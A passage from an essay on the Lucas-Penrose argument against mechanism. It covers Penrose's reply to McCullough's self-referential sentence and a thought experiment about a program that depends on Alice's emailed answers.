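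Penrose objects to a related example, McCullough's sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." He finds it too similar to "This sentence is false", and says that his argument concerns methods that mathematicians share, not one person's beliefs. Alice's program avoids the first objection because it clearly either halts or doesn't. But it isn't a purely mathematical example, since its behavior depends on an email from outside. Removing the email would require a program that predicts Alice's replies. Such a program exists if her reasoning is computable, so ruling it out would require first settling the question that Lucas and Penrose set out to answer.
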